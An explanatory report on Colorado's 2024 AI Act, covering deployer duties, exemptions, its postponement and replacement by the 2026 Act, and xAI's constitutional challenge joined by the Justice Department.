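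The deployer also had to check once a year that the system was not causing discrimination. The Act did not specify which test to use or how large a gap mattered. Rice and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a law that prescribes measures may prescribe bad ones, but they also report civil society groups' worry that companies could too easily declare their own systems fair. That worry seems justified, since a hotel chain that combined its front-desk and kitchen applicants, as in the earlier example, could have completed its yearly check without seeing either gap.

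The remaining duties concerned the public. A deployer had to describe on its website the high-risk systems it used, how it managed their risks, and what information it collected. Before a system contributed to a consequential decision, the deployer had to tell the person that it was using the system and explain in plain language what the system was for. If the decision went against the person, the deployer owed them:

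- the main reasons for the decision, including how and how much the system contributed
- the type of data that the system processed, and where the data came from
- a chance to correct wrong personal data
- a chance to appeal, with human review if "technically feasible"

A company could refuse an appeal if appealing was not in the person's best interest, for instance because a delay might endanger their life. The Act set no deadline for the statement of reasons or for deciding an appeal. It also did not require the human reviewer to have any training or the power to overturn the result.

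Finally, a deployer that discovered that its system had caused algorithmic discrimination had to notify the attorney general within 90 days.

### A lender's year under the Act

Consider a car-loan company in Denver that has 120 employees, is not a bank, and buys its credit-scoring model from a software vendor. The postponement law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), had left the content of these duties unchanged. If the June 2026 start date had held and the Act had stayed in force, the lender's first year might have looked like this:

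| Date | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| June 30, 2026 | The lender must have its risk program and website statement in place and must have reviewed the model for discrimination |
| July 14, 2026 | The lender refuses a nurse's application for an $18,000 loan |
| October 1, 2026 | The vendor releases a new version of the model that also uses bank-account data |
| December 30, 2026 | Deadline for an impact assessment of the new version |
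| March 1, 2027 | The lender concludes that the new version discriminates against women |
| May 30, 2027 | Deadline for notifying the attorney general |
| June 30, 2027 | Deadline for the second yearly review |

The lender would also need a first impact assessment. The statute required one for any system that a company deployed on or after the start date, and "at least annually" for systems in use. It did not set a deadline before deployment, although Harris and colleagues and the law firm Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act* both describe the assessment as due by then. A cautious lender would have finished one by June 30.

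When the nurse applies, the lender tells her that a scoring model will be a substantial factor in its decision. It also tells her about any right she has under Colorado's privacy law to opt out of certain automated profiling. Her score is low, and a loan officer turns her down. The lender then explains that the main reason was two missed payments, that the score largely determined the decision, and that the payment data came from a credit bureau. She sees that the missed payments belong to someone with a similar name, asks the lender to correct the record, and appeals to another loan officer.

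Any lender would have been familiar with part of this, because federal law already requires creditors to give reasons when they refuse credit. Harris and colleagues warn that the overlap would need careful handling. For the nurse, the Act mainly added the explanation of what the model contributed and the appeal.

The October release counts as an intentional and substantial modification if the bank-account data create a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. They probably do, since patterns of income and spending can act as proxies for sex or ethnicity. The lender must also record in the December assessment whether it has used the model as the vendor intended.

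In the new year the lender compares approval rates and finds that the new version of its model approves 68% of men and 52% of women. The model marks applicants down for irregular deposits, which are common among part-time workers, but in the lender's records irregular deposits do not predict missed payments. On March 1 its lawyers advise it that the gap is unlawful, and the lender has until May 30 to inform the attorney general.

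The duty to notify the attorney general gave companies a reason to avoid concluding that their systems discriminated. Because algorithmic discrimination was unlawful by definition, reporting it came close to admitting a violation, while a lender that never reached a firm conclusion about a gap had nothing to report. The yearly review made it harder for companies to avoid looking for discrimination, but it could not force them to interpret ambiguous results against themselves.

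The lender did not have to tell the vendor about the problem. If it did so on March 15, the vendor would have until June 13 to warn the attorney general and its other customers. If the lender said nothing, those customers might keep using the same faulty version.

### Small deployers and other exemptions

A company could skip the risk program, the impact assessments, the yearly review and the website statement if it met four conditions the whole time it used the system. It had to have fewer than 50 full-time employees, use the system as the developer intended, never train it on the company's own data, and give consumers any suitable impact assessment the developer had supplied. A lender with 49 full-time employees would lose the exemption if it hired one more or adjusted the model with its own loan records.

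Small deployers still had to use reasonable care, give notices and reasons, offer a chance to appeal, and report any discrimination they discovered. Without a yearly review, they were less likely to discover it. Rice and colleagues attribute the exemption to concern for small firms that buy ready-made products and have few resources to examine them. They point out that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, took a different view in 2023 when it acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using ready-made AI systems without adequate testing or monitoring.

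Other exemptions depended on the industry. An insurer complied automatically if it was subject to Colorado's separate insurance law on algorithms and predictive models. A bank or credit union complied automatically if its regulators examined it under rules on high-risk AI that were at least as strict as the Act and required regular audits for discrimination. Cooley rightly calls this exemption "murky", because each bank would have had to work out whether its regulators' guidance was strict enough. The car-loan company could not use this exemption.

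Health-care providers covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, were exempt for AI recommendations that took effect only if a provider acted on them and that were "not considered to be high risk". Rice and colleagues observe that the Act did not make clear whether "high risk" had its usual meaning here. If it did, the exemption added little, because most of the Act applied only to high-risk systems.

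The Act also exempted systems that a federal agency such as the Food and Drug Administration had approved, and work under contract for the Defense Department, the Commerce Department or NASA, except work on systems for employment or housing decisions. It did not prevent a company from complying with other laws or from fighting fraud without facial recognition. The Act also disclaimed any obligation that would harm freedom of speech, but xAI still sued on First Amendment grounds. A company that relied on one of these exemptions had to prove that it qualified.

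### The affirmative defense and the attorney general

A company that had violated the Act could still avoid liability through an affirmative defense, which lets a defendant win even if the accusation is true. The company had to have fixed the violation after discovering it through feedback it had invited, an internal review, or adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. It also had to otherwise comply with a recognized risk-management framework.

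The car-loan company would have a good chance of meeting the first condition, because it found the gap through its own review. It could cure the violation by withdrawing the faulty version and reconsidering the women it had refused. On the framework condition, the Colorado Department of Law described the NIST framework as sufficient, but the statute required compliance with that framework "and" ISO/IEC 42001. A company that followed only NIST's guide would have had to argue that it qualified under an alternative clause, which accepted other recognized frameworks if they were at least as strict as the Act. For their risk programs, deployers could use either framework, because the statute joined the two with "or".

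The defense covered companies that found their own mistakes, but not those that first learned of a violation from the attorney general, however quickly they fixed it. The Act gave companies no general right to a warning and time to comply. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force also found firm disagreement over whether to add one.

Only the attorney general could bring a case under the Act. Each violation counted as a deceptive trade practice and carried a penalty of up to $20,000. The attorney general could demand a developer's documentation or a deployer's risk policy and impact assessments without first suspecting a violation. Colorado's open records law did not apply to documents obtained this way, so a rejected applicant could not get them from the state.

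The Act did not change an applicant's rights under other laws, and the presumption and the affirmative defense applied only in cases brought by the attorney general. If the nurse sued the lender under an older discrimination law, the lender could offer its impact assessments as evidence that it had been careful, but the court would not have to presume that it had been.

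## Why did the law not start on February 1, 2026?

The 2024 Act did not start on February 1, 2026 because Colorado's legislature could not agree on how to amend it and postponed it instead. Governor Polis had asked for changes on the day he signed it. Technology companies and consumer advocates then negotiated for two years, and their talks failed twice in 2025. They did not agree until May 2026, when lawmakers replaced the Act.

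Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, a Democrat from Denver, sponsored all four main bills. The original law divided lawmakers far more than its replacement did, according to the roll calls in LegiScan's *CO SB205* (2024) and the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

| Bill | Purpose | Other main sponsors | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 24-205, May 2024 | Create the 2024 Act | Titone, Rutinel | 23–11, then 28–7 on the House's version | 41–22 |
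| SB 25-318, May 2025 | Amend it | Titone | Committee rejected it, 5–2 | No vote |
| SB 25B-004, August 2025 | Postpone it to June 30, 2026 | Bacon | 32–2, then 29–3 on the House's version | 48–14 |
| SB 26-189, May 2026 | Replace it from January 1, 2027 | Coleman, Duran, Bacon | 34–1, then 34–1 on the House's version | 57–6 |

### Polis signs with reservations

Rodriguez introduced the original bill on April 10, 2024, and it passed four weeks later with only Democrats as sponsors. The Connecticut bill he used as a model stalled after that state's governor threatened to veto it. Some people at the Capitol expected Polis to do the same. The Colorado Sun (2024) reports that he felt comfortable signing because the distant start date left time to improve the law.

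In his letter to lawmakers, Polis warned in particular against a "patchwork" of state rules. He asked industry leaders and others to "fine tune the provisions" before the law took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Weiser later promised in an open letter to revise the law. Businesses therefore had good reason to doubt that the text would stay unchanged until the start date, and to lobby for a better version.

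The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, called the process "rushed". Business groups complained in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) that lawmakers had not addressed most of their concerns. The bill also had critics on the other side. The Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, testified against it in the House. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought its enforcement was weak, but he considered the bill as good as he could hope for because he traced its origins to model legislation by a company that sells hiring software.

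Workday, which Derek Mobley is suing, told The Colorado Sun that it had worked with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. It praised the new law as "a critical first step" and hoped other states would follow. Few did, and governors vetoed similar bills in California in the fall of 2024 and in Virginia in March 2025. Each veto strengthened the argument that Colorado was putting its own companies at a disadvantage.

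### The amendments of 2025 fail

Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone introduced their amending bill, SB 25-318, about a week before the committee hearing on May 5, 2025. The bill would have removed the duty of reasonable care, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law*. It would also have delayed the most demanding tasks until 2027 and exempted companies with fewer than 100 workers, rather than fewer than 50.

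These were large concessions, but nobody spoke in favor of the bill at the hearing. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) lists nine witnesses. Five opposed it, four from the Colorado Technology Association and one from the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce. Three, representing bankers and two technology groups, wanted amendments, and the AFL-CIO was neutral. Seth Sternberg, a technology executive who had served on the legislature's AI task force, called the bill "a last minute, poorly executed patch".

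Rodriguez was prepared to move the start date from February to April 2026. Brittany Morris Saunders, the technology association's president, wanted to move it to the end of 2026. After hearing her objections, Rodriguez asked the committee to kill his own bill. Kjersten Forseth of the AFL-CIO complained that the industry had received "90% of what they wanted" and could not agree internally on the rest, as The Colorado Sun (2025) reports.

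Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the law, also wanted it delayed. He called the 2024 Act "problematic" and recommended waiting a year (*Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, 2025). He thought deployers might start by only disclosing their use of AI, and that developers should be responsible for impact assessments. He also warned that supervising so many deployers would be a "massive enforcement challenge" for his department.

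Later on the day of the hearing, Polis, Weiser, Denver's mayor and three Colorado Democrats in Congress asked the legislature to delay the Act until January 2027. The session had two days left. On May 6, House Democrats tried one last time to postpone the Act. That attempt also failed, and the session ended with the February date unchanged.

### The special session and the dispute over liability

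Polis called lawmakers back in August 2025, mainly to close a budget gap of about $750 million that resulted from federal tax cuts. He also put the AI law on the agenda, which displeased Rodriguez. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* reports that there were four competing bills and more than 150 lobbyists.

Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican, proposed repealing the Act and relying on existing consumer protection law, but a committee rejected his proposal by three votes to two. Another bill would have delayed the Act's start until October 2026. Representative Weinberg proposed delaying it until August 2027 and exempting businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Rodriguez's own bill, SB 25B-004, would have replaced much of the Act with simpler disclosure duties. It passed its first committee by four votes to three.

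By Sunday, August 24, the sponsors were telling colleagues that they had a deal. It fell apart within a day over an amendment that made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable when an AI system discriminated. Under that rule, a victim can collect an entire court award from either of them.

Suppose the Denver hotel chain rejects a woman because of a discriminatory score, and a court awards her $100,000, finding the chain 80% at fault and the software company 20%. If each pays only its own share, she must collect $80,000 from the chain and $20,000 from the software company. If the chain is bankrupt, she may get only $20,000. Under joint and several liability, the software company would owe her the full $100,000 and would have to try to recover the chain's share itself.

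Technology companies argued that no other state had such a rule for AI and that developers would leave Colorado to avoid it. Loren Furman, the president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, predicted that all businesses would face higher legal risks. Titone replied that the companies "didn't want to be responsible for the products that they make", according to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*. Rodriguez asked whether a company whose system decides who gets hired or receives medical care should "ever be held to account".

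Joint liability protects a victim who cannot collect from one of the businesses, since she had no say in how they divided the work. But it also makes a software company pay for harm caused by customers it cannot supervise. The companies' objection was strongest where a deployer misused a product and much weaker where the product was faulty.

Facing defeat in the Senate, Rodriguez reduced the bill to a delay of the law's start date. The Senate approved the delay on August 25. The House passed an amended version the next day, which is probably why news reports give two different Senate votes. Several Republicans cosponsored the bill. All of the Senate's "no" votes and 12 of the 14 in the House came from Democrats, many of whom opposed any delay, as The Colorado Sun (2025) reports. Titone had taken her name off the bill and urged colleagues to reject it.

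The delay helped the technology companies, even though the text of the Act survived. They had been asking for more time since May, and they gained another full legislative session in which to get the law rewritten. Business Law Today argues instead that the delay was no victory for them, because the Act survived.

### Cost, vague terms and small firms

Polis argued for reopening the law partly because of its cost to government. In his call for the special session, he said the Act "inadvertently imposes high costs" on the state, local governments and businesses. State budget director Mark Ferrandino estimated the state's own cost at $2.5 million to $5 million a year, and Polis said it could reach $6 million, according to Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*.

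Titone told Denver7 that the figure stunned her, because she remembered that the official cost estimate from 2024 included no extra money for state agencies. *SB 25B-004* (2025), by the nonpartisan Colorado Legislative Council Staff, who also wrote the 2024 estimate, explains why. In 2024 the bill did not clearly apply to any existing state system, since most of them followed rules that people had programmed. Software suppliers later added generative AI to products that agencies already used, and agencies disagreed about which of their systems the Act covered.

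The courts' administrators, for example, concluded that the law covered a system that gives people on probation a risk score. They asked for seven full-time positions to comply, and the legislature's budget committee gave them half a position. The two estimates therefore differed mostly because they made different assumptions about how many systems the law would cover. Even $6 million would have been less than 1% of the budget gap that lawmakers had come back to close.

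Nobody produced a comparable figure for businesses. Jonathan Singer of the Boulder Chamber told lawmakers that some companies were pausing expansions or considering a move to another state. The Gazette reports that a technology company worth billions of dollars cited the Act as a concern when it decided to leave. Organizations of school boards and school executives said they could not afford to comply by February. In a US Chamber of Commerce survey described by HR Dive, 65% of small businesses were worried about the cost of differing state technology laws. The survey measured worry about many laws, so it cannot show what Colorado's would have cost. Supporters replied that the lack of rules was already harming workers and consumers, who could lose a job or an apartment because of a program they did not know about.

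The complaint about vague terms started with the definition of AI, which the Colorado Technology Association thought could describe all software. Weiser agreed that AI was hard to separate from other software. The association also objected to the right to appeal, arguing that applicants would not know whether a program had discriminated against them and so could appeal any decision "simply because it was adverse". But applicants usually cannot learn whether a score was wrong until someone reexamines it, so a right that depended on proof of discrimination would have helped very few people.

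Jenifer Waller of the Colorado Bankers Association said at the May 2025 hearing that the amending bill's wording would force a bank to send a notice every time it blocked a suspicious card payment. Banks block these payments automatically, and credit card fraud had come to $275 million the year before. Lawmakers could address this objection with a precise exception, and the 2026 Act excludes fraud prevention from its definition of a consequential decision.

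The two sides disagreed about whether a firm's number of employees was a sensible basis for exempting it. Technology groups argued that disclosure duties were hardest on companies without legal departments. The 2024 Act exempted only small deployers from its heavier duties, so a start-up that sold AI software had to meet the same developer duties as a large company. Weiser wanted to exempt start-ups that were at most five years old, had raised at most $10 million and had at most $5 million in revenue. Scherer thought the existing exemption was already "way too broad". A company with 20 employees can sell a program that scores a million applicants, and rejection by a small employer harms an applicant just as much. The 2026 Act has no exemption based on the number of employees, but it drops the assessments and risk programs that small firms had most wanted to avoid.

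### The working group and the vote of May 2026

In October 2025, the governor's office convened a working group that included lawmakers, the attorney general's office, consumer groups, technology companies, hospitals and school districts. During the winter, the group concentrated on liability, appeals and several definitions (The Sum & Substance, *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*, 2026).

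On March 17, 2026, Polis announced that the group had agreed unanimously on a new framework. The framework replaced the audit requirements with notices to consumers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (2026). It also proposed making developers and deployers each liable for their own part in any harm, which removed the main obstacle from the previous August. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that even the group's members thought the proposal needed more work.

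The bill itself did not appear until May 1, close to the end of the session. By then xAI had sued and a court had suspended enforcement, and President Trump had singled out Colorado in an executive order against state AI laws. The old duties were due to begin in eight weeks. The bill then moved quickly:

| Date in May 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduce SB 26-189 |
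| 5 | The first Senate committee approves it, 5–0 |
| 7 | The full Senate passes it, 34–1 |
| 9 | The House passes an amended version, 57–6 |
| 12 | The Senate accepts the House's changes |
| 14 | Polis signs it |

The May 5 hearing was very different from the one a year earlier. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists 12 witnesses who supported the bill, ten who asked for amendments, one who was neutral and none who opposed it. Supporters included the Colorado Technology Association, the ACLU of Colorado, a disability rights coalition, the Colorado Education Association and the hospitals' association. Business, consumer and labor groups asked for amendments, including the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, a trade group for consumer data companies, Consumer Reports, a communications workers' union and the Boulder Area Labor Council.

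Each side probably got what it wanted most, since businesses no longer had to do the impact assessments and consumer advocates kept the notices and a chance of human review. Titone, who had refused to put her name to the delay, signed on as a cosponsor. CBS News quotes Rodriguez as saying of his original law that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time".

At the signing, Coleman, whose full name is James Rashad Coleman, said he had once applied for a job as Rashad and heard nothing. Two weeks later he applied for the same job as James and got it. His experience was much like the résumé experiments with names, and he wanted to make sure that software did not repeat what people had done to him.

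Some advocates thought the compromise conceded too much. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the Washington privacy group EPIC, objects that the new law exempts many industries that are likely to use such systems and does not let individuals sue over violations. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year of enforcement, assuming the work would take less than half of one full-time employee's time.

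### Was the 2024 Act in force after June 30, 2026?

The 2026 Act did not repeal the 2024 Act before June 30, so signing it did not by itself stop the older law from taking effect. Most accounts nevertheless say the 2024 Act never took effect. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, concludes from the signing that the older law "will not take effect".

Plural Policy's *SB24 205* (2024) gives the effective date of the 2024 Act as May 17, 2024, the day Polis signed it. The Act was part of Colorado's statutes from then on, and only its duties started later. The postponement bill changed the start date in each duty separately, so that a deployer had to use reasonable care "on and after June 30, 2026". To stop the duties from beginning that day, the legislature had to repeal them or change the date again.

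Section 5 of the 2026 Act makes the repeal and the new text effective on January 1, 2027, except for a few provisions that took effect when Polis signed the Act. Those provisions supply funding, require the attorney general to write certain rules, and let the insurance commissioner update others. None of them removes the old duties. The effective date listed on the legislature's web page, May 14, 2026, applies only to these early provisions.

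So on a literal reading, the Denver hotel chain had to use reasonable care and keep a risk-management program from June 30 to December 31, 2026, but the state could not punish it if it did neither.

The attorney general's August draft gives this reading some support. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* cites section 1707 "as enacted by SB24-205" as one source of the department's authority to make rules. An agency can use that authority only while it exists, so the department apparently thought at least this part of the 2024 text was still law.

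The department also had a practical reason to cite it. Section 1706(5) of the 2026 Act gives the attorney general a general power to make rules, but section 5 does not bring that subsection into force early. It instead lists section 1706(6), which covers adding parties to a lawsuit and has little use before the rest of the Act applies. This looks like a numbering mistake, and if it is, the department needed the old power to write general rules before January. The citation is still weak evidence about the old duties, because the draft also relies on a broader power in the Consumer Protection Act, and a careful drafter lists every power that might apply. The draft rules would not start until January 1, 2027.

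The literal reading of section 5 is the stronger one because the wording is clear and the legislature could have changed the start date again, as it had with a short bill nine months earlier. A business could still plausibly argue that lawmakers, who had just rejected the compliance duties almost unanimously, cannot have wanted it to build a compliance program for six months and then abandon it.

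The dispute has had almost no practical effect, because the April court order prevents the attorney general, the Act's only enforcer, from acting on violations in those months. According to LawFuel, he has also said that he does not intend to enforce either law until he has finished the rules. Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026) aptly describes the 2024 Act as "dead in any practical sense". However, the 2026 Act contains no clause forgiving earlier violations, so a business would depend on the court order if a later attorney general tried to pursue one.

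Private businesses could still dispute whether the 2024 law was in force in September 2026, even though nobody could enforce it then. For example, if a software company had promised in a contract to comply with every law in force that month, its customer might claim that the promise included the 2024 law's duties, and a judge would have to decide whether it did.

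## Could the courts or the federal government block the law?

A federal judge could block the 2026 Act and Congress could override it, but President Trump cannot cancel it by executive order. No court has ruled on whether either of Colorado's AI laws is constitutional, but the attorney general cannot enforce the 2026 Act on January 1, 2027 unless a federal court changes its order of April 27, 2026. He agreed to that order, and xAI is preparing to ask for an injunction. The order protects every business, although some lawyers have described it as a promise to xAI alone. xAI's lawsuit challenged the 2024 Act, and most of its arguments concern provisions that the 2026 Act drops.

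### What xAI is challenging

xAI filed X.AI LLC v. Weiser in the federal court in Denver on April 9, 2026. Its main product is Grok, a language model that the public uses as a chatbot and that businesses use in their own work. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company describes personnel departments that can screen résumés with Grok and mortgage brokers who can process documents with it. It argues that such uses make Grok a high-risk system and xAI a developer under the 2024 Act. xAI does not claim to be a deployer, so its suit leaves the deployers' duties alone.

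The complaint has six counts: two about free speech, two about interstate commerce, one about vague terms and one about equal protection. Colorado has not answered them. Its answer was due on June 12, but the court suspended that deadline in April, so the state's likely defense can only be inferred from earlier cases.

### Is a hiring score speech?

xAI's main claim rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech or to compel it. The company argues that choosing training data and tuning a model are expressive acts, like designing a video game or arranging a social media feed. Reducing algorithmic discrimination would mean making those choices differently. A state that demands the change is therefore forcing xAI to express Colorado's views on fairness, and is also denying users Grok's unaltered answers.

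If a judge accepted this argument, Colorado would have to show that the Act is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling goal. Few laws pass this test, known as strict scrutiny. xAI says the Act fails it because older statutes already prohibit discrimination in hiring, lending and housing. It also objects that the Act singled out certain subjects, since Grok would be subject to extra requirements when it helps choose an employee but not when it writes computer code. Finally, xAI argues that the exception for uses that increase diversity favors one viewpoint.

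Colorado can reply that it was regulating decisions about people and affected speech only as a side effect. In Rumsfeld v. FAIR (2006), the Supreme Court observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring does not become a speech law because it forces an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. Similarly, when the Denver hotel chain rejects everyone who scores below 70, the score is part of the decision Colorado was regulating.

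The reply is less convincing when Grok writes a paragraph about a candidate and a recruiter reads it as she would a reference letter. The Supreme Court has also ruled against Colorado on similar grounds, holding in 303 Creative v. Elenis (2023) that the state could not use its anti-discrimination law to make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples.

xAI probably overstates how much it would have to change. It claims that every technique for meeting the duty of care requires altering the training data, the model's architecture or its fine-tuning. But its own list of techniques includes rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question, and a developer can do that without retraining anything. A developer could also test the product and warn its customers about the results.

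The duty covered only a system's intended and contracted uses. xAI's consumer terms already forbid using Grok for high-stakes automated decisions about others, so the Act would have had little effect on what Grok tells the public. The enterprise terms contain no such express ban, so the conflict was over what xAI sells to businesses.

### Compelled disclosures

The second count challenges the requirement that developers write documents about their systems' risks. Governments can usually require a business to state plain facts about what it sells. Under Zauderer, a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertisements, judges review such requirements leniently when the statements are purely factual and uncontroversial.

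xAI argues that Zauderer does not apply. A developer describing how it reduces "algorithmic discrimination" has to adopt Colorado's definition of the term, and scholars disagree about how to measure bias at all. The company also cites recent decisions that treated required disclosures strictly, including NetChoice v. Weiser (2025), from the same Denver court, which concerned statements about a product's risks.

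Colorado can naturally compare the required disclosures to a product manual, since the hotel chain cannot use the scoring program sensibly unless its maker explains what data went into it and where it fails. xAI answers that Colorado could test models itself and that developers already publish similar information. The second point is weak because the reports xAI cites about Grok measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, and the hotel chain would learn nothing from them about career breaks. Outside testing is a more serious alternative, but it would not reveal the training data and would miss effects that depend on a particular employer's applicants.

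This claim was stronger than the first because the Act plainly required developers to write something. The outcome would have depended on whether the judge considered that writing a technical description or a statement of opinion.

### A Colorado patient in another state

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have inferred from this a rule, called the "dormant" Commerce Clause, that states may not unduly burden that trade even where Congress has passed no law.

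The 2024 Act protected Colorado residents wherever they were. xAI gives the example of a resident who visits an out-of-state clinic that uses Grok in a medical decision about her. The company, which is registered in Nevada and has its headquarters in California, could then owe Colorado a penalty for something that happened entirely outside the state.

The main obstacle for xAI is National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs. Most of the affected farms were in other states and had to change how they worked. xAI relies on a footnote in the decision that distinguishes laws directly regulating out-of-state transactions by people with "no connection to the State". But the Act applied only to developers doing business in Colorado, and xAI acknowledges having customers and many registered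 users there. The clinic is still a hard case for the state, though a judge could bar Colorado from applying the law to such cases and leave the rest in force.

In its fourth count, xAI asks the court to weigh the law's burden on interstate trade against its local benefits. xAI says that it would have to change Grok nationwide, and that the legislature made no findings that AI systems discriminate. It adds that none of the major enterprise developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, is headquartered in Colorado.

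That last fact would matter more if the Act had favored local companies, but it treated Colorado and California developers alike. For xAI to win, the burden must be "clearly excessive" when weighed against the law's benefits, and a law that applies equally to everyone rarely fails that test. As evidence of those benefits, the state could now cite the study of pymetrics, in which about one job in ten had a suspicious gap against Black applicants.

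### Vague terms

A law violates due process if an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so vague that officials can enforce it however they like. xAI raises many questions about the 2024 Act, including who has to perceive a person's race before it counts as a perceived characteristic, whether "historical discrimination" includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century, and whether one customer's complaint is a "credible report".

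Some of these are good questions, but most laws would fail if raising such questions were enough to strike them down. Courts have applied "reasonable care" to drivers, doctors and manufacturers for generations, and they tolerate more uncertainty in laws with civil penalties. They are stricter about laws that restrict speech, so this count depends partly on the first. The attorney general's rules could also have clarified the terms. xAI considers it a further defect that the official who enforces the law would decide what it means, but many regulators have both powers.

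The complaint cites criticism of the law by the defendant, Attorney General Weiser, who said in August 2025 that the bill was "really problematic" and needed fixing. Calling a law bad policy does not concede that it is unconstitutional, though the remark is awkward for Weiser now that he must defend the law.

### The Justice Department's two theories

The US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico allowed it to do so the same day, and Colorado did not object. According to Gibson's summary of the docket, he relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which lets the federal government join any equal protection case that its attorney general certifies as important to the public. This may be why the department argues only equal protection and leaves the speech and commerce claims to xAI.

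*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Jenner & Block, separates the Justice Department's argument into two theories. One is that the Act compelled discrimination, because a company liable for unequal results will adjust its system until results are equal across groups, and adjusting results by race or sex is itself unequal treatment.

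In the hotel example, adding ten points to every woman's score would fit that description. The software company could instead stop penalizing career breaks, which would help the ten men who had taken one as well as the 40 women, without classifying anyone by sex. The Act also covered only "unlawful" impact, so a company could keep a criterion that produced unequal results if it could show a job-related need for it.

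The department still has a point about incentives. Proving that a criterion is necessary costs money, and a company worried about liability may prefer to quietly adjust its results so that they are similar across groups. The Supreme Court recognized this danger in Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), when it ruled against a city that had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates did better. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate impact law is compatible with equal protection. But federal employment law has included disparate impact liability for decades, and a district judge who accepted the department's theory would cast doubt on that law too, which is a strong reason for caution.

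The other theory is that the Act authorized discrimination by exempting efforts to expand a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. xAI makes the same complaint in its sixth count, arguing that a developer could escape liability by building a system for that purpose, while a neutral developer would bear the full cost of compliance.

Colorado could answer that the exception only limited a new liability and did not permit anything that older laws prohibited. The exception also applied only where diversity was the "sole purpose", so a general chatbot like Grok could not qualify. This was still probably the most vulnerable part of the Act. Since the Supreme Court ended race-conscious college admissions in 2023, governments have needed very specific reasons for treating racial preferences more favorably, and Colorado's legislature gave none. But winning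 on this point might not have helped developers much, because a judge could have struck out the exception and left the duty of care in place, which would have made the law stricter.

### What is left to challenge in the 2026 Act

Courts seldom decide whether a repealed law was constitutional, so xAI will need to rewrite its complaint to challenge the 2026 Act, as the April order allows. The Justice Department will need to do the same.

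| Claim | What it attacked in the 2024 Act | What remains in the 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Altered speech | The duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Almost nothing |
| Compelled disclosure | Developers' statements about discrimination risks | Narrower disclosures |
| Out-of-state conduct | Protection of Colorado residents anywhere | Protection of job applicants who live in Colorado, among others |
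| Burden on trade | The cost of changing and documenting Grok | A smaller cost |
| Vagueness | "Algorithmic discrimination", "substantial factor" | New terms such as "materially influence" |
| Equal protection | The duty of care and the diversity exception | Almost nothing |

The disclosure claim still has the clearest duties to challenge, because the working group's March 2026 framework kept narrower disclosure duties for developers, as xAI's complaint acknowledges. But the claim is weaker than before. A developer that describes a tool's uses and limits no longer has to adopt a contested definition of discrimination, so its statements look more like the plain facts that Zauderer allows the government to require.

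Vagueness could be a more serious issue. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) describes a test that covers software if it is a "non-de minimis factor" in a decision, and a right to human review only to the extent commercially reasonable. Businesses can reasonably ask how small a factor must be to fall outside the test. Clear final rules would weaken a vagueness claim, which gives xAI a reason to wait for them.

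The equal protection claims challenged the diversity exception and disparate impact liability, and the 2026 Act contains neither. The exception was part of the definition of algorithmic discrimination, a term the 2026 Act does not use. Disparate impact liability survives in older statutes such as the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, but the Justice Department would have to challenge those statutes, not the 2026 Act, to remove it.

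xAI also has to show that the new law regulates it at all, since Grok is a general product that customers adapt to many purposes. The company's best evidence is commercial. It says that it is gaining customers who will use Grok to help make decisions about loans, insurance and housing.

### Whom the April order protects

xAI and Weiser first asked for a pause on April 24, the day the Justice Department joined. A revised request from all the parties followed the same day. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the revised version on April 27 and dismissed the first as moot. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) attributes the successful motion only to xAI and Weiser, but the federal government agreed to it too.

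Lawyers have described the result differently. Cooper and colleagues write that Weiser agreed not to enforce the Act "against xAI". Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes protection for alleged violations in general. The text of the order supports the broader reading. The US District Court for the District of Colorado told the attorney general not to start enforcement or an investigation for "alleged violations" up to a certain date. It did not limit this to violations by xAI, though it named the company in the next paragraph, which set a deadline for the motion. xAI's complaint had asked only for protection "against xAI", so narrower wording was available to the parties.

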